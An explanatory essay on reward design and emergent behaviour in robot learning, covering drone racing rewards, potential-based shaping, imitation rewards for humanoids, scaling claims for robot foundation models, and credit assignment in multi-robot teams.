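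Each pairing raced only three times on physical drones. If two drones were equally good, one of them would still win all three races a quarter of the time, so these results are only suggestive. The sparse policy trained with a rival was the only one to complete the physical lemniscate track with obstacles. Its average physical speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.43 m/s, compared with 0.76 m/s for the drone trained alone on progress, and it crashed less often than that drone. On the complex track, it won two of their three races, and the third was a draw after a collision.

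On the physical lemniscate, however, the two tied on average win rate, although the sparse policy did better when they raced each other. Its average was pulled down by three draws against the dense policy trained with a rival, which coped badly with real hardware and lost consistently to the other opponents. In those races the sparse policy crashed once at the start, as both drones rushed for the central gate, and twice when it had a clear lead. Its opponent was flying in ways the sparse policy had not met in training.

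Some of the policy's behaviour was clearly tactical. On the complex track it averaged 5.9 m/s against an active opponent but 5.3 m/s once the opponent had crashed, and its speed through the final gate dropped from 8.3 to 5.4 m/s. With no opponent left to beat, it had little reason to take risks. In one physical race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced the drone behind it into the frame. This counts as emergent behaviour because no reward term explicitly rewards blocking, though a single collision is weak evidence that the policy blocks regularly.

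### Does a progress reward penalise detours?

Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the failures at obstacles to the progress reward, which they say discourages the drone from moving away from the gate. The reward does discourage this at a single step, but not over the whole flight.

Suppose that the next gate is 5.0 m away behind an obstacle. The drone backs off to 5.6 m, comes round to 3.0 m and then passes the gate. Its rewards are −0.6, 2.6 and 3.0, which add up to 5.0. A drone with a clear path also earns 5.0. The intermediate distances cancel in the sum, which telescopes:

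$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (d_{t-1} - d_t) = d_0 - d_T.$$

In effect, the progress reward is a gate bonus given gradually as the drone approaches the gate. Reaching a gate 5 m away gives 5 points in total by any route, and a drone that stops in front of the obstacle gets no more points while it waits.

Discounting could change this, because it reduces the later gains more than the early loss. Suppose, pessimistically, that the drone loses 0.6 at once and recovers all 5.6 only after $n$ steps. The detour still beats staying put as long as $\gamma^n > 0.6/5.6 \approx 0.107$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this holds for up to 222 steps, or 4.4 seconds at 50 decisions a second, while a full lap of the clear complex track took 5.7 seconds. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the limit falls to 0.4 seconds, and the detour could be worth less than staying put. Pasumarti and colleagues do not state their discount factor, but 0.9 would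 be unusually low for a task like this.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For every move from $s$ to $s'$, the designer then adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Any policy that was optimal before is still optimal, and no new policy becomes optimal. A shaping reward of any other form may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

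The proof rests on the same cancellation. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes the shaped return over $T$ steps as

$$G' = G + \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $G$ is the original return. The policy has no influence on the starting state. If the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term for the final state vanishes as the task runs on for ever. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy.

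A simulated bicycle shows what happens without the cancellation. Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the rider for heading towards a goal but did not penalise it for heading away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. In Klassen's simplified version, each step carries a penalty of 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together earn 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus comes from a potential, the step back loses the 3 gained by the step forward, and the round trip loses 2 overall.

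The progress reward almost has the safe form. Setting $\Phi = -d$ gives $F = d_{t-1} - \gamma d_t$, which differs from the progress reward by $(1-\gamma)d_t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is 1% of the remaining distance at each step.

The progress reward departs further from the theorem when a run ends early. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must be zero in every state where an episode can end, or the leftover term may change the best policy. With that correction, shaping adds the same total to every flight, however it ends. The progress reward has no such correction, so a drone that flies 2 m closer and hits an obstacle keeps its 2 points, less any crash penalty. Crashing may therefore score higher than hanging back, though flying around the obstacle still scores higher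 than either.

The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the potential in advance. The drone's progress reward never changed during training, so a changing reward cannot explain its failure. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods, many of which revise their guidance as the robot learns, and considers it unresolved how the pace of revision relates to the stability of learning.

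### Exploration

The most likely explanation is a difference in exploration, since the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the best policy. Flying straight at the gate is probably a local optimum. A slight turn away lowers the reward immediately, and the drone makes up the loss only if it completes the detour, which it has never done. Under the gate rewards, the same turn barely lowers the reward, so the drone can wander until it happens to get past.

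The failures fit this account fairly well. On the lemniscate, the drone trained on progress hit gates or obstacles 175 times in 50 runs, as expected if it kept heading straight for the gate. On the complex track, it hit none and finished no laps. It may have hung back in front of an obstacle, although the count excludes crashes into the ground and flights out of bounds. Pasumarti and colleagues give the same account in their introduction, saying that prescriptive rewards constrain exploration.

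Theory also connects shaping to exploration. Many learning algorithms keep running estimates, called Q-values, of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the starting Q-values. Shaping therefore acts as a set of prior beliefs about which states are good, which experience can correct. The drones learned by a different kind of algorithm, so the proof applies to them only by analogy, but straight-line distance is clearly a poor prior belief next to a wall.

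Even perfect guidance can fail if the learner starts with unsuitable Q-values. Müller and Kudenko gave a learner on a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, the true value of every square. It learned quickly when its Q-values all started at zero, but when they all started at 1 or all at −1, it had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

Engineers could test the explanation by starting some practice flights on the far side of the obstacle, much as Yin and colleagues started their robot arm with the object nearly in place. If the problem is exploration, the drone trained on progress should then learn the course, but if the reward favours staying close to the gate, the drone should give up the detour even after practising it.

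Another option is to measure distance along a route round the obstacle, so that the drone gains reward throughout the detour. If that worked, the problem would be measuring distance through a solid object, not dense rewards in general. Pasumarti and colleagues accept that a roughly planned path could work for static obstacles like theirs, but object that it would fail when obstacles move. This is a fair defence of outcome rewards, because a designer who prescribes a route has to know a good one, and needs a new one whenever the course changes.

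### How sparse is the sparse reward?

Pasumarti and colleagues describe their method as "rewarding agents only for finishing a lap before their opponent", but their formula also gives a reward at each gate, roughly once a second at racing speed. A reward only for winning would arrive once per race. On a six-gate lap, a drone that leads throughout gets 110 points before penalties, while one that trails throughout still gets 30, so a beginner can learn to fly the course long before it can win.

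The lap bonus keeps the emphasis on the result. A drone that trails its rival through five gates and overtakes it at the sixth earns 85 points, while the rival earns 55.

How often a reward arrives is separate from how much it prescribes, though people often use "dense" to mean prescriptive. Heess and colleagues rewarded their simulated quadruped for forward speed at every step without specifying a gait. In the drone study, the gate rewards prescribe very little, since the rules of the race already require the drone to pass the gates in order. The turning penalty influences the flying style more, and it applies at every step. The study therefore compares rewards for required events with a reward for approaching each gate in a straight line. It doesn't show that a robot can learn to race from the final result alone.

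### Tactics from a dense reward

Six months later, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) in Zurich got tactical flying from a reward that was mostly for progress towards the next gate. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes how they trained 220-gram quadrotors to race in groups of up to four. The reward also included a small bonus for race position and penalties for turning fast and for flying very close to an opponent. At 15 m/s, a drone receives about 0.3 per step for progress but at most 0.01 for leading.

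Geles and colleagues report that the drones learned to block opponents and to yield when overtaking was unsafe. The reward partly specifies yielding by penalising closeness, but it does not specify blocking. In five one-on-one races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion, the policy finished every time, while Schaepper completed 53% of the course on average before crashing. He tended to fall behind early and then take risks to catch up.

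Tactics therefore don't require a sparse reward. Opponents seem to matter more, partly because they become harder to beat as they improve. But the Zurich track had no obstacles, so this result doesn't weaken the strongest evidence against progress rewards. It does conflict with the poor results of the drones that Pasumarti and colleagues trained with a dense reward and a rival. Geles and colleagues used a different network and kept the competitive term small. They also trained in stages, starting with invisible opponents and gates twice their normal size.

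The training opponents also differed, which may explain the crashes against an unfamiliar drone. Geles and colleagues drew three-quarters of the opponents from earlier versions of the same policy and the rest from a fixed pool of 20 others. For comparison, they trained four policies together, much as Pasumarti and colleagues had trained two. These four avoided one another almost perfectly by settling on complementary lines, but when each raced against copies of itself, they completed only about 60% of the course. Training with the same few partners seems to make a policy brittle even under a dense reward, so the sparse reward probably did not cause the crashes.

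Prescriptive terms also give designers something to adjust. Raising the weight on closeness made the Zurich drones slower and safer, and lowering it made them faster and more prone to crash. A designer who rewards only winning has no such setting and must accept whatever balance of speed and risk wins races.

### Prescribing the movement itself

Makers of humanoid robots often prescribe much more than a direction of travel. They record a person moving and add a style reward, which pays the robot for resembling the recording. In a simple version,

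$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + w \exp\!\left(-k\,\lVert q_t - q_t^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2\right),$$

where $q_t$ lists the robot's joint angles, $q_t^{\text{ref}}$ lists those in the recording at the same moment, and $w$ sets how much resemblance is worth.

Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a walking controller for the company's Figure 02 robot. The company wanted heel strikes, toe-offs and arms that swing in time with the legs, and judged that reinforcement learning might otherwise settle on a worse gait that lacked them. So it rewarded the robot for imitating human walking, as well as for following a commanded speed, saving power and withstanding disturbances. Figure says that ten robots walked on the same network without individual tuning, but it gives no comparison with a policy trained without the imitation reward.

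The case for a style reward is good even without that comparison. If customers want a robot that walks like a person, human-like walking is part of the result, and rewards for speed or economy don't specify it. A style reward also decides between gaits that would otherwise score equally well. Without one, the gait can depend on the random seed, as it did for the humanoid that Heess and colleagues trained, and a company with a fleet to maintain would rather avoid that.

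The recording also makes exploration easier, because a humanoid has so many joints that random movement rarely produces a kick. *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a system that first learned human kicking motions and then added perception of the ball. On a real Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, 91.3% of kicks succeeded across varied ball positions, lighting and physical disturbances.

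A robot that learns by imitation inherits the limits of what it copies. In Boston Dynamics' *Can Football Teach a Robot to Move*, engineers describe recording a footballer, and one of their own staff, in a motion-capture suit to train the humanoid Atlas. They had to adapt the movements because Atlas's joints do not match a person's exactly. A movement that is economical for a human body may not be economical for Atlas, and training a policy only to imitate does not test whether it is. A recorded kick also has fixed timing, which is awkward when the ball is rolling.

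### Drills before matches

The American company Skild AI combined the two approaches to teach a G1 robot to play football. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), Skild started from S1, its robot foundation model, and trained it on drills such as kicking and dribbling at different speeds. Each drill had its own reward and a human movement to follow. S1 then played against recent versions of itself for more than 140 simulated years, with goal scoring as the objective and no further demonstrations.

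Skild reports that S1 learned in this second stage to dribble past defenders, shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall. It also reports early signs of passing in four-player games, and says the policy can play against people and other robots in the real world. None of these tactics had its own reward. But the designers prescribed how to kick and dribble, and left open when to do so, so Humanoids Daily is right to warn that a headline about self-play could suggest the robot discovered football unaided.

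This division makes sense if the designers know what a good kick looks like but cannot list every situation in a match. Skild has not yet published its detailed training methods, and its announcement does not show any benefit for commercial work. Training a second robot on goals alone would show whether the drills were necessary or only saved time, and whether they kept a G1 from finding a better way to move a ball.

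## Do robots trained on large datasets gain abilities designers can count on?

Skild started with a robot foundation model and then gave its football player drills. Engineers usually train such models to copy recorded behaviour, with no reward for completing a task. The companies that build them still report abilities that nobody demonstrated in the training data, and they choose their data and model sizes partly in the hope of getting more of them.

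### Copying on a large scale

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a current example from Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco. They began with Gemma 3, a Google network with 4 billion adjustable numbers that already relates images to text. They added a smaller network that produces motor commands, and trained the combination mainly on recordings of robots at work. For the robot's actions, training maximises

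$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot has recently sensed, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the next stretch of recorded actions, and $C_t$ is the prompt. Training therefore makes the recorded actions more probable under the policy. A well-folded shirt adds nothing to this objective.

The training recordings include failed attempts and clumsy demonstrations. A policy that copied them all equally would learn an average of good and bad work, so each recording has labels for its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. At run time, the engineers prompt the robot for quality 5 and no mistakes. A version trained without these labels did worse at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

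Rewards still shaped some of π0.7's skill indirectly. Some of the recordings it learned to copy come from earlier specialist models that Physical Intelligence had trained by reinforcement learning.

The word "emergent" is also harder to apply here, because nobody can watch everything in a dataset of this size to check whether it already shows a given ability. An engineer with fifty demonstrations can do that in an afternoon. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to quantify how new a test instruction is because their data is so broad.

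### The sweet potato and the shirt

In π0.7's best-known demonstration, a robot loads a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, Physical Intelligence found only two training episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, plus some footage from a public dataset in which a different robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. The Decoder considers this very close to the potato task, while the company calls the episodes "quite different" from what its own robot does. Both descriptions are fair, since the robot and the object are different but the order of the steps is the same.

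Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in using an air fryer 5% of the time without instructions and 95% of the time when a person guided it. It's hard to say whether that counts as being able to use an air fryer. Engineers can train another policy on the coaching sessions to give the instructions, but a person has to coach the robot through the task first.

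Folding shirts is better evidence. A two-armed industrial robot, the UR5e, folded T-shirts with 80% success, although the company had collected no folding data on it. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempts with the same robot. The company can check that this ability was new to the robot, because it only has to know which robots it recorded folding laundry.

These are all the developer's own measurements. Exame notes that robotics has no widely accepted benchmark for such claims, and that Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 with its own earlier models. Google DeepMind is pursuing similar breadth. Its aims include whole-body control, fine dexterity and teamwork (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). To judge any such ability, a buyer would need to know what the training data left out as well as how often the robot succeeded.

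### Learning from people on video

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, handled novelty more carefully by deciding beforehand what the robot recordings would lack. They used π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model whose robot data covered packing eggs into cartons but not sorting them by colour. They filmed five hours of people sorting eggs, then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a small, specific dataset, in this case an equal mix of the human video and robot recordings of the most similar task. Three other tests used three hours of human video each.

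| What only the human video covered | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |
| Tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing unfamiliar objects from a table | 53% | 63% |

With two cartons, putting eggs down at random gets about half of them right, so 57% is little better than chance.

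Kareer and colleagues then repeated the tests with models first trained on different shares of the variety in the robot data. Human video did not help models trained on none or a quarter of that variety, but it clearly helped those trained on three-quarters or all of it. Adding data from other kinds of robot helped further. In the dresser test, video did not help models trained on up to half of the variety and may even have made them worse.

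In the egg task, no amount of earlier robot data taught the robot to sort, but broader training let it learn sorting from video. The researchers described hand and gripper movements in similar coordinates but wrote no other special method for translating one into the other. This is a fairly precise example of an ability that appeared with varied data. The measurements come from Physical Intelligence and the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Kareer did the work as an intern at the company, so they aren't an outside check.

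### Half a million hours

The American company Generalist has made the largest claims about scale. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes training on 270,000 hours of real-world object handling. The engineers trained models on different amounts of this data, fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how badly it predicted the next action in recordings it had not seen. More data reduced the error on every set, roughly according to

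$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the error, $D$ is the amount of data, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each set of tasks. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for example, ten times the data would cut the error by about a fifth.

Generalist also ran blind comparisons on physical robots, and models with more pretraining (the broad training before fine-tuning) succeeded more often. Different people collected the two datasets in different places, so the models had not already seen the test tasks.

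In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, trained on more than half a million hours. It compared three models:

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns are easier to compare because they differ mainly in pretraining. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the company also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model, so data alone did not produce the 99%.

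In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a robot succeeded 59% of the time on average over ten tasks after a single demonstration of each, with no further training. The demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, was placed in the model's 30-second memory. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task raised the average to 83%. The engineers say they had not trained the model to learn from demonstrations in this way. In pretraining it saw only continuous recordings, whereas a demonstration in memory cuts abruptly to the present. The tasks were short and simple, and Generalist says that skills learned this way are more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

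In a university study, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and six-legged robots, and it controlled real robots without further training. The study varied robot bodies rather than household tasks, so it is stronger evidence for the general benefit of scale than for any particular company's claim.

### Steady progress that looks like a jump

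Generalist describes a "phase transition" in its models, and Kareer and colleagues describe a critical threshold. Some apparent thresholds come from the arithmetic of combining the success rates of a task's steps. If a chore has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole chore succeeds with probability $p^{10}$. If the robot can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, each step's probability of success becomes $1-(1-p)^2$.

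| Reliability of each step | Chore succeeds, no retries | Chore succeeds, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 66% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 98% |

When each step is 80% reliable, one more percentage point of step reliability raises the chore's success rate without retries by about 1.3 points. At 95%, it adds about 6 points. Steady improvement in the steps therefore looks like a sudden gain in ability to anyone who tracks only whether the whole chore succeeds. If servicing a robot vacuum took ten such steps, Generalist's success rates of 2%, 50% and 99% would correspond to step reliabilities of about 68%, 93% and 99.9%.

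This argument doesn't explain the phase transition in Generalist's account, which concerns prediction error, and prediction error doesn't multiply over steps. A model with 1 billion adjustable numbers stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. That difference is real, but the gap between 1 and 6 billion is too wide to show how sudden it was. Kareer and colleagues scored the egg task by the number of eggs in the right place, so compounding can't account for most of that gain either. Their result suggests that variety in the data mattered, but six levels of pretraining are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep slope.

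The retry column also shows why abilities nobody planned can be valuable. A robot gains more from learning to notice a failed step and try again than from raising its step reliability from 0.80 to 0.95.

Designers who measure how well a robot does each step of a chore can see the chore becoming feasible long before the robot completes it. But they must know the chore to list its steps, so the method can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought of.

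### Low error and a robot that barely moves

A robot can learn to predict recorded actions well and still fail at its tasks. A University of Toronto student describes an example in *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*. The student and a research lead spent six weeks training a simulated humanoid for the BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge, a Stanford competition in household tasks, and their entry scored 1.78%.

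Early in the work, the policy had very low error on unseen recordings, yet the robot mostly jittered in place. The policy had learned to read the joint positions and continue the current movement. This predicts recordings well because a moving arm usually keeps moving, but a robot that starts from rest has no movement to continue. The team fixed this by hiding the joint positions during much of the training, at first 60% of the time, which forced the policy to use the cameras.

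The robot also lost track of its progress through a task. For example, it would carry a box to the garage and leave again without putting it down. The usual method replans at every step and averages the policy's overlapping predictions. With this method, the policy might treat a door as closed when the robot was already halfway through the doorway. When the team made the robot carry out 50 actions before taking a new observation, success on navigation tasks rose from roughly 30% to 100%. π0.7 receives up to six earlier images from each camera, which should ease this problem.

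Yet under the same policy the robot backed away from failed grasps, repositioned itself and tried again, which the student says no demonstration contained. It may have retried for much the same reason that it forgot the box, because the policy has no memory. When an object is on the table and the gripper is empty, such a policy does what the recordings show for that scene and reaches for the object. It is harder to explain why the robot backed away first.

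The student warns that harmful behaviour could appear the same way the retries did, since nobody predicted them and the team found them by watching test runs. That follows, but it doesn't indicate how likely harmful behaviour is. An entry that completes so little of its work is also better evidence about ways to fail than about what larger models can do.

### When more demonstrations stopped helping

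In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that adding demonstrations eventually stopped improving a policy trained to copy them. The task was for a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk to a bowl and pick it up. A scripted controller in simulation supplied 150,000 demonstrations in about as many different rooms. A policy trained on 5,000 of them succeeded in 40% of simulated tests. The success rate rose to 67% with 50,000 demonstrations and stayed there with all 150,000.

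The script used information that the robot lacked. It had the bowl's exact position and moved through numbered phases: reach, descend, close, lift. The robot received only its current camera images and joint positions, so it had to infer when the script would have changed phase. It often grasped as soon as the bowl was nearby and missed. Another 100,000 demonstrations from the same script did not give the robot the missing phase information.

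Rayyan and colleagues then trained the copied policy further by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for fetching the bowl and 0 otherwise. The robot made eight attempts from each starting position, and the algorithm reinforced those that did better than the others from the same position. Success in simulation rose to 83%. The robot now kept walking until the bowl was within reach before grasping it, although no reward term was based on distance.

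In rooms the physical robot had never seen, its success rate rose from 56.7% (17 of 30 fetches) to 73.3% (22 of 30), a difference that could be due to chance. The simulated result is more reliable because it comes from 100 tests per policy.

Training with rewards could not replace learning from demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same training to the policy that had seen only 5,000 demonstrations, its success rate never rose above 42%. They explain that a policy has nothing to reinforce when all eight attempts in a group fail, and that a weak policy produces many such groups. But if every starting position gave a 40% chance of success, all eight attempts would fail less than 2% of the time. The explanation works only if the weak policy nearly always succeeds from some positions and nearly always fails from others.

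FetchMan doesn't refute the scaling claims, because its demonstrations all came from one script for one task, whereas Generalist and Physical Intelligence collect theirs from many people and settings. Generalist also reports that quality and diversity matter more than volume. Rayyan and colleagues think that a short memory of past images would probably make the phases partly recoverable. Their result still shows that an outcome reward can correct an error that copying preserves, and that a designer who counts hours of data may be counting many repeats of the same information.

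### Betting on abilities nobody has named

A team that enlarges a dataset expecting new abilities may be unable to name any of them, whereas a team that rewards a drone for winning can at least define winning. Generalist says it did not set out to build a robot that learns from one example. In such projects, designers aim for a general capacity to learn and recover, and they choose particular uses after they see what the model does.

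The best argument for relying on emergent abilities is that the most useful ones are often those nobody would have listed. When someone bumps a washer out of position in GEN-1's gripper, the robot may put it down and pick it up again, push it partway into its slot to adjust its grip, or bring in the other hand. An engineer could specify each of these responses, but would still not have anticipated the next mishap. This approach has also reduced the need for task-specific data in some tests, where GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth as much.

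But a trend in average error doesn't guarantee any particular ability, and some of the abilities that emerge are unwanted. Engineers fine-tuned GEN-1.5 models only to put one block in one bowl, but the models sometimes sorted blocks by colour or category. This might please someone tidying a playroom, but it would be a fault on a packing line. Generalist concedes that emergent behaviours can be "at times a liability", because what counts as success depends on the user.

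Each ability should be specified and tested before anyone relies on it, and the tests have to be long. If a robot completes $n$ independent attempts without failing, its true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, so its failure rate on that task could be as high as about 3.5%. For its run of 1,800 blocks, the limit is 0.17%, provided that the company did not pick the best of several runs. Even a 99% success rate may be too low. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, or 300 an hour at full speed, so it would spoil about three boxes an hour.

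Defenders of relying on emergent abilities can reply that nobody can test an unlimited list of abilities, and that a robot confined to the tested ones would lose the unplanned recoveries that make it useful. That argument is sound for research, where an unexpected ability does little harm and may teach something. A factory operator needs to know only three things: how often the robot finishes one job, what it does when that job goes wrong, and which actions it must never take. Engineers can test the first two even if nobody programmed the recovery behaviour, and the third may need limits enforced while the robot runs.

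The companies' products suggest that they don't expect customers to rely on untested abilities. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers the company's latest models to outside developers, who upload their own data and fine-tune a model for each application. Broad pretraining reduces the data they need, which is its best-supported benefit. Physical Intelligence also expects to update the models rapidly. A customer who switches to a new model would have to repeat the tests, because it may have lost a recovery behaviour the old one had, or gained a habit such as sorting.

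## Why does coordination among robots change the answer?

The designer of a robot team must decide which robots work, wait or give way, as well as how much of each robot's movement to prescribe. Behaviour is harder to prescribe for a team than for a single robot because there is more to decide and the right action for each robot depends on what the others are doing at that moment. Designers also have more reason to want behaviour they have not written down, because a team can divide its labour.

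### Ten robots on one floor

Suppose that ten robots share a floor and that each can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. One robot has five actions. The team has

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

joint actions at every step, and each extra robot multiplies the number by five. A single policy for the whole team would have to choose among nearly ten million options in every situation. Ten separate policies have only 50 to consider between them, which is one reason why engineers often train decentralised policies, where each robot acts on its own local observations.

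The large number of possible joint actions is weaker evidence against prescribing behaviour than it looks, because one rule can cover many of them. Traffic codes govern millions of drivers with rules such as "keep right". But someone has to foresee each kind of situation and know a good rule for it. A designer may not know how many of the ten robots should be in a narrow tunnel at once, or how that number should change when one breaks down.

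Splitting the team into separate policies also has costs. Each robot sees only part of the scene, so two robots can enter a long tunnel from opposite ends, each having seen an empty passage. The other cost is non-stationarity, which means that the problem a robot is learning to solve changes while it learns. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the chance that agent $i$ ends up in state $s'$ after taking action $a_i$ in state $s$ as

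$$P_i^t(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j^t(a_j \mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents and $\pi_j^t$ is agent $j$'s policy at time $t$ in training. The physics, $P$, stays fixed. But $P_i^t$ shifts whenever another agent updates its policy.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for getting through a tunnel and a penalty of 2 for meeting another robot head-on. If the robot at the far end gives way 80% of the time, the average reward for entering is $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. If that robot then learns to press on and gives way only 40% of the time, the average falls to −0.8. The first robot's experience is now misleading, even though the tunnel hasn't changed.

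Training each robot alone would avoid this, but the robots would not have learned to act around one another. Altmann and colleagues trained simulated agents separately to pass through a narrow gap, and the agents did worse when they had to share it.

### Paying robots to stay out of the way

A made-up tunnel shows what a designer can do instead of assigning roles. When $n$ robots dig, the team brings out

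$$G(n) = n\left(1 - \frac{n}{10}\right)$$

loads a minute. Every extra robot carries something but slows down the rest. Five robots bring out 2.5 loads, eight bring out 1.6, and ten block the tunnel completely.

Suppose the diggers split the output equally and seven are already at work. An eighth robot can join them and receive $1.6/8 = 0.2$, or wait and receive nothing. So it digs, although this cuts the team's output from 2.1 to 1.6. A ninth robot would also gain by joining, and would reduce the output to 0.9.

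The trouble is that 0.2 says little about what the eighth robot contributed. Working out each robot's contribution to a joint result is called credit assignment. A difference reward does it by comparing the team's output with what the output would have been without robot $i$:

$$D_i = G(\text{all}) - G(\text{all but } i).$$

The eighth digger receives $1.6 - 2.1 = -0.5$. A robot that waits receives 0, so it learns to wait.

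| What each robot receives | Eighth robot digs | Eighth robot waits | Where the team settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal share among diggers | 0.2 | 0 | At least nine digging |
| The whole team's output | 1.6 | 2.1 | Five digging |
| The difference reward | −0.5 | 0 | Five digging |

Rewarding every robot with the team's whole output gives the same incentive as the difference reward, because robot $i$ cannot affect what the others would produce without it. But the difference reward is easier to learn from. Suppose the eighth robot digs in a round when five others are digging, then waits in the next round, when seven others are. The team's output is 2.4 and then 2.1, so digging looks like the better choice. The difference reward is −0.1 for digging and 0 for waiting, which correctly favours waiting.

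The formula doesn't specify which five of the ten robots should dig, and there are 252 ways to choose them. The designers wanted a division of labour and got one, but none of their rules or rewards assigned particular robots to particular roles. Coordination can therefore be a design goal even when the roles are emergent.

Difference rewards have practical limits. Calculating them requires knowing what the team would have produced without robot $i$. A simulator can recalculate this, but the operators of a real mine can't repeat the same shift without the robot. The reward also evaluates one robot's choice while holding the others' choices fixed. If eight diggers all receive −0.5 and all leave, the tunnel is empty, and each of them would now gain 0.9 by going back in. Training has to prevent them from all switching at the same time.

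### Digging with virtual pheromones

Aina and Ha (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied a more realistic tunnel, though only in simulation. Their robots fetched pellets through a narrow passage on a grid and brought them home. After weighting, a robot received 0.5 for each step towards its current destination, 10 for picking up a pellet and 20 for delivering it. A robot that bumped into another while not carrying a pellet lost 0.4. The reward had no term for resting or taking turns.

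They added features one at a time. Robots that learned independently, each for its own reward, did well in ones and twos. Sharing the pellet rewards across the team was not enough for larger groups, and four robots often jammed in the tunnel. Aina and Ha then gave them a virtual pheromone map, modelled on the chemical trails of ants. Each robot leaves a mark where it has been, including whether it was carrying a pellet, and others can read the marks in neighbouring cells. The strength of a mark changes as

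$$\rho(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,\rho(t) + \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the amount a robot adds and $\alpha$ is the rate of decay. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a mark of strength 1 would fade to 0.35 ten steps after the robot left, so its strength would hint at how recently somebody had passed.

With pheromones, three or four robots learned to space themselves out before the tunnel and to yield inside it, but five still got stuck. The remedy was to train two robots first, freeze their policies, and add the others one by one, so that only one policy was changing at a time. Two of the five robots then rested while the other three carried pellets.

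Aina and Ha compared the full method with independent learners and with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent method that they classify as learning from joint actions. The table shows pellets delivered per episode.

| Robots | Pheromones and staged training | Independent learners | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 87 | 63 | 99 |
| 3 | 102 | 99 | 92 |
| 4 | 115 | 73 | 57 |
| 5 | 114 | 79 | 21 |
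| 6 | 105 | 43 | 22 |
| 7 | 109 | 32 | 3 |
| 8 | 110 | 35 | 2 |

Of the three methods, only the full method still works with eight robots, but eight robots deliver slightly fewer pellets in total than four do. Deliveries per robot fall from about 29 to about 14. If pellet delivery is the only goal, there is no reason to use eight robots instead of four.

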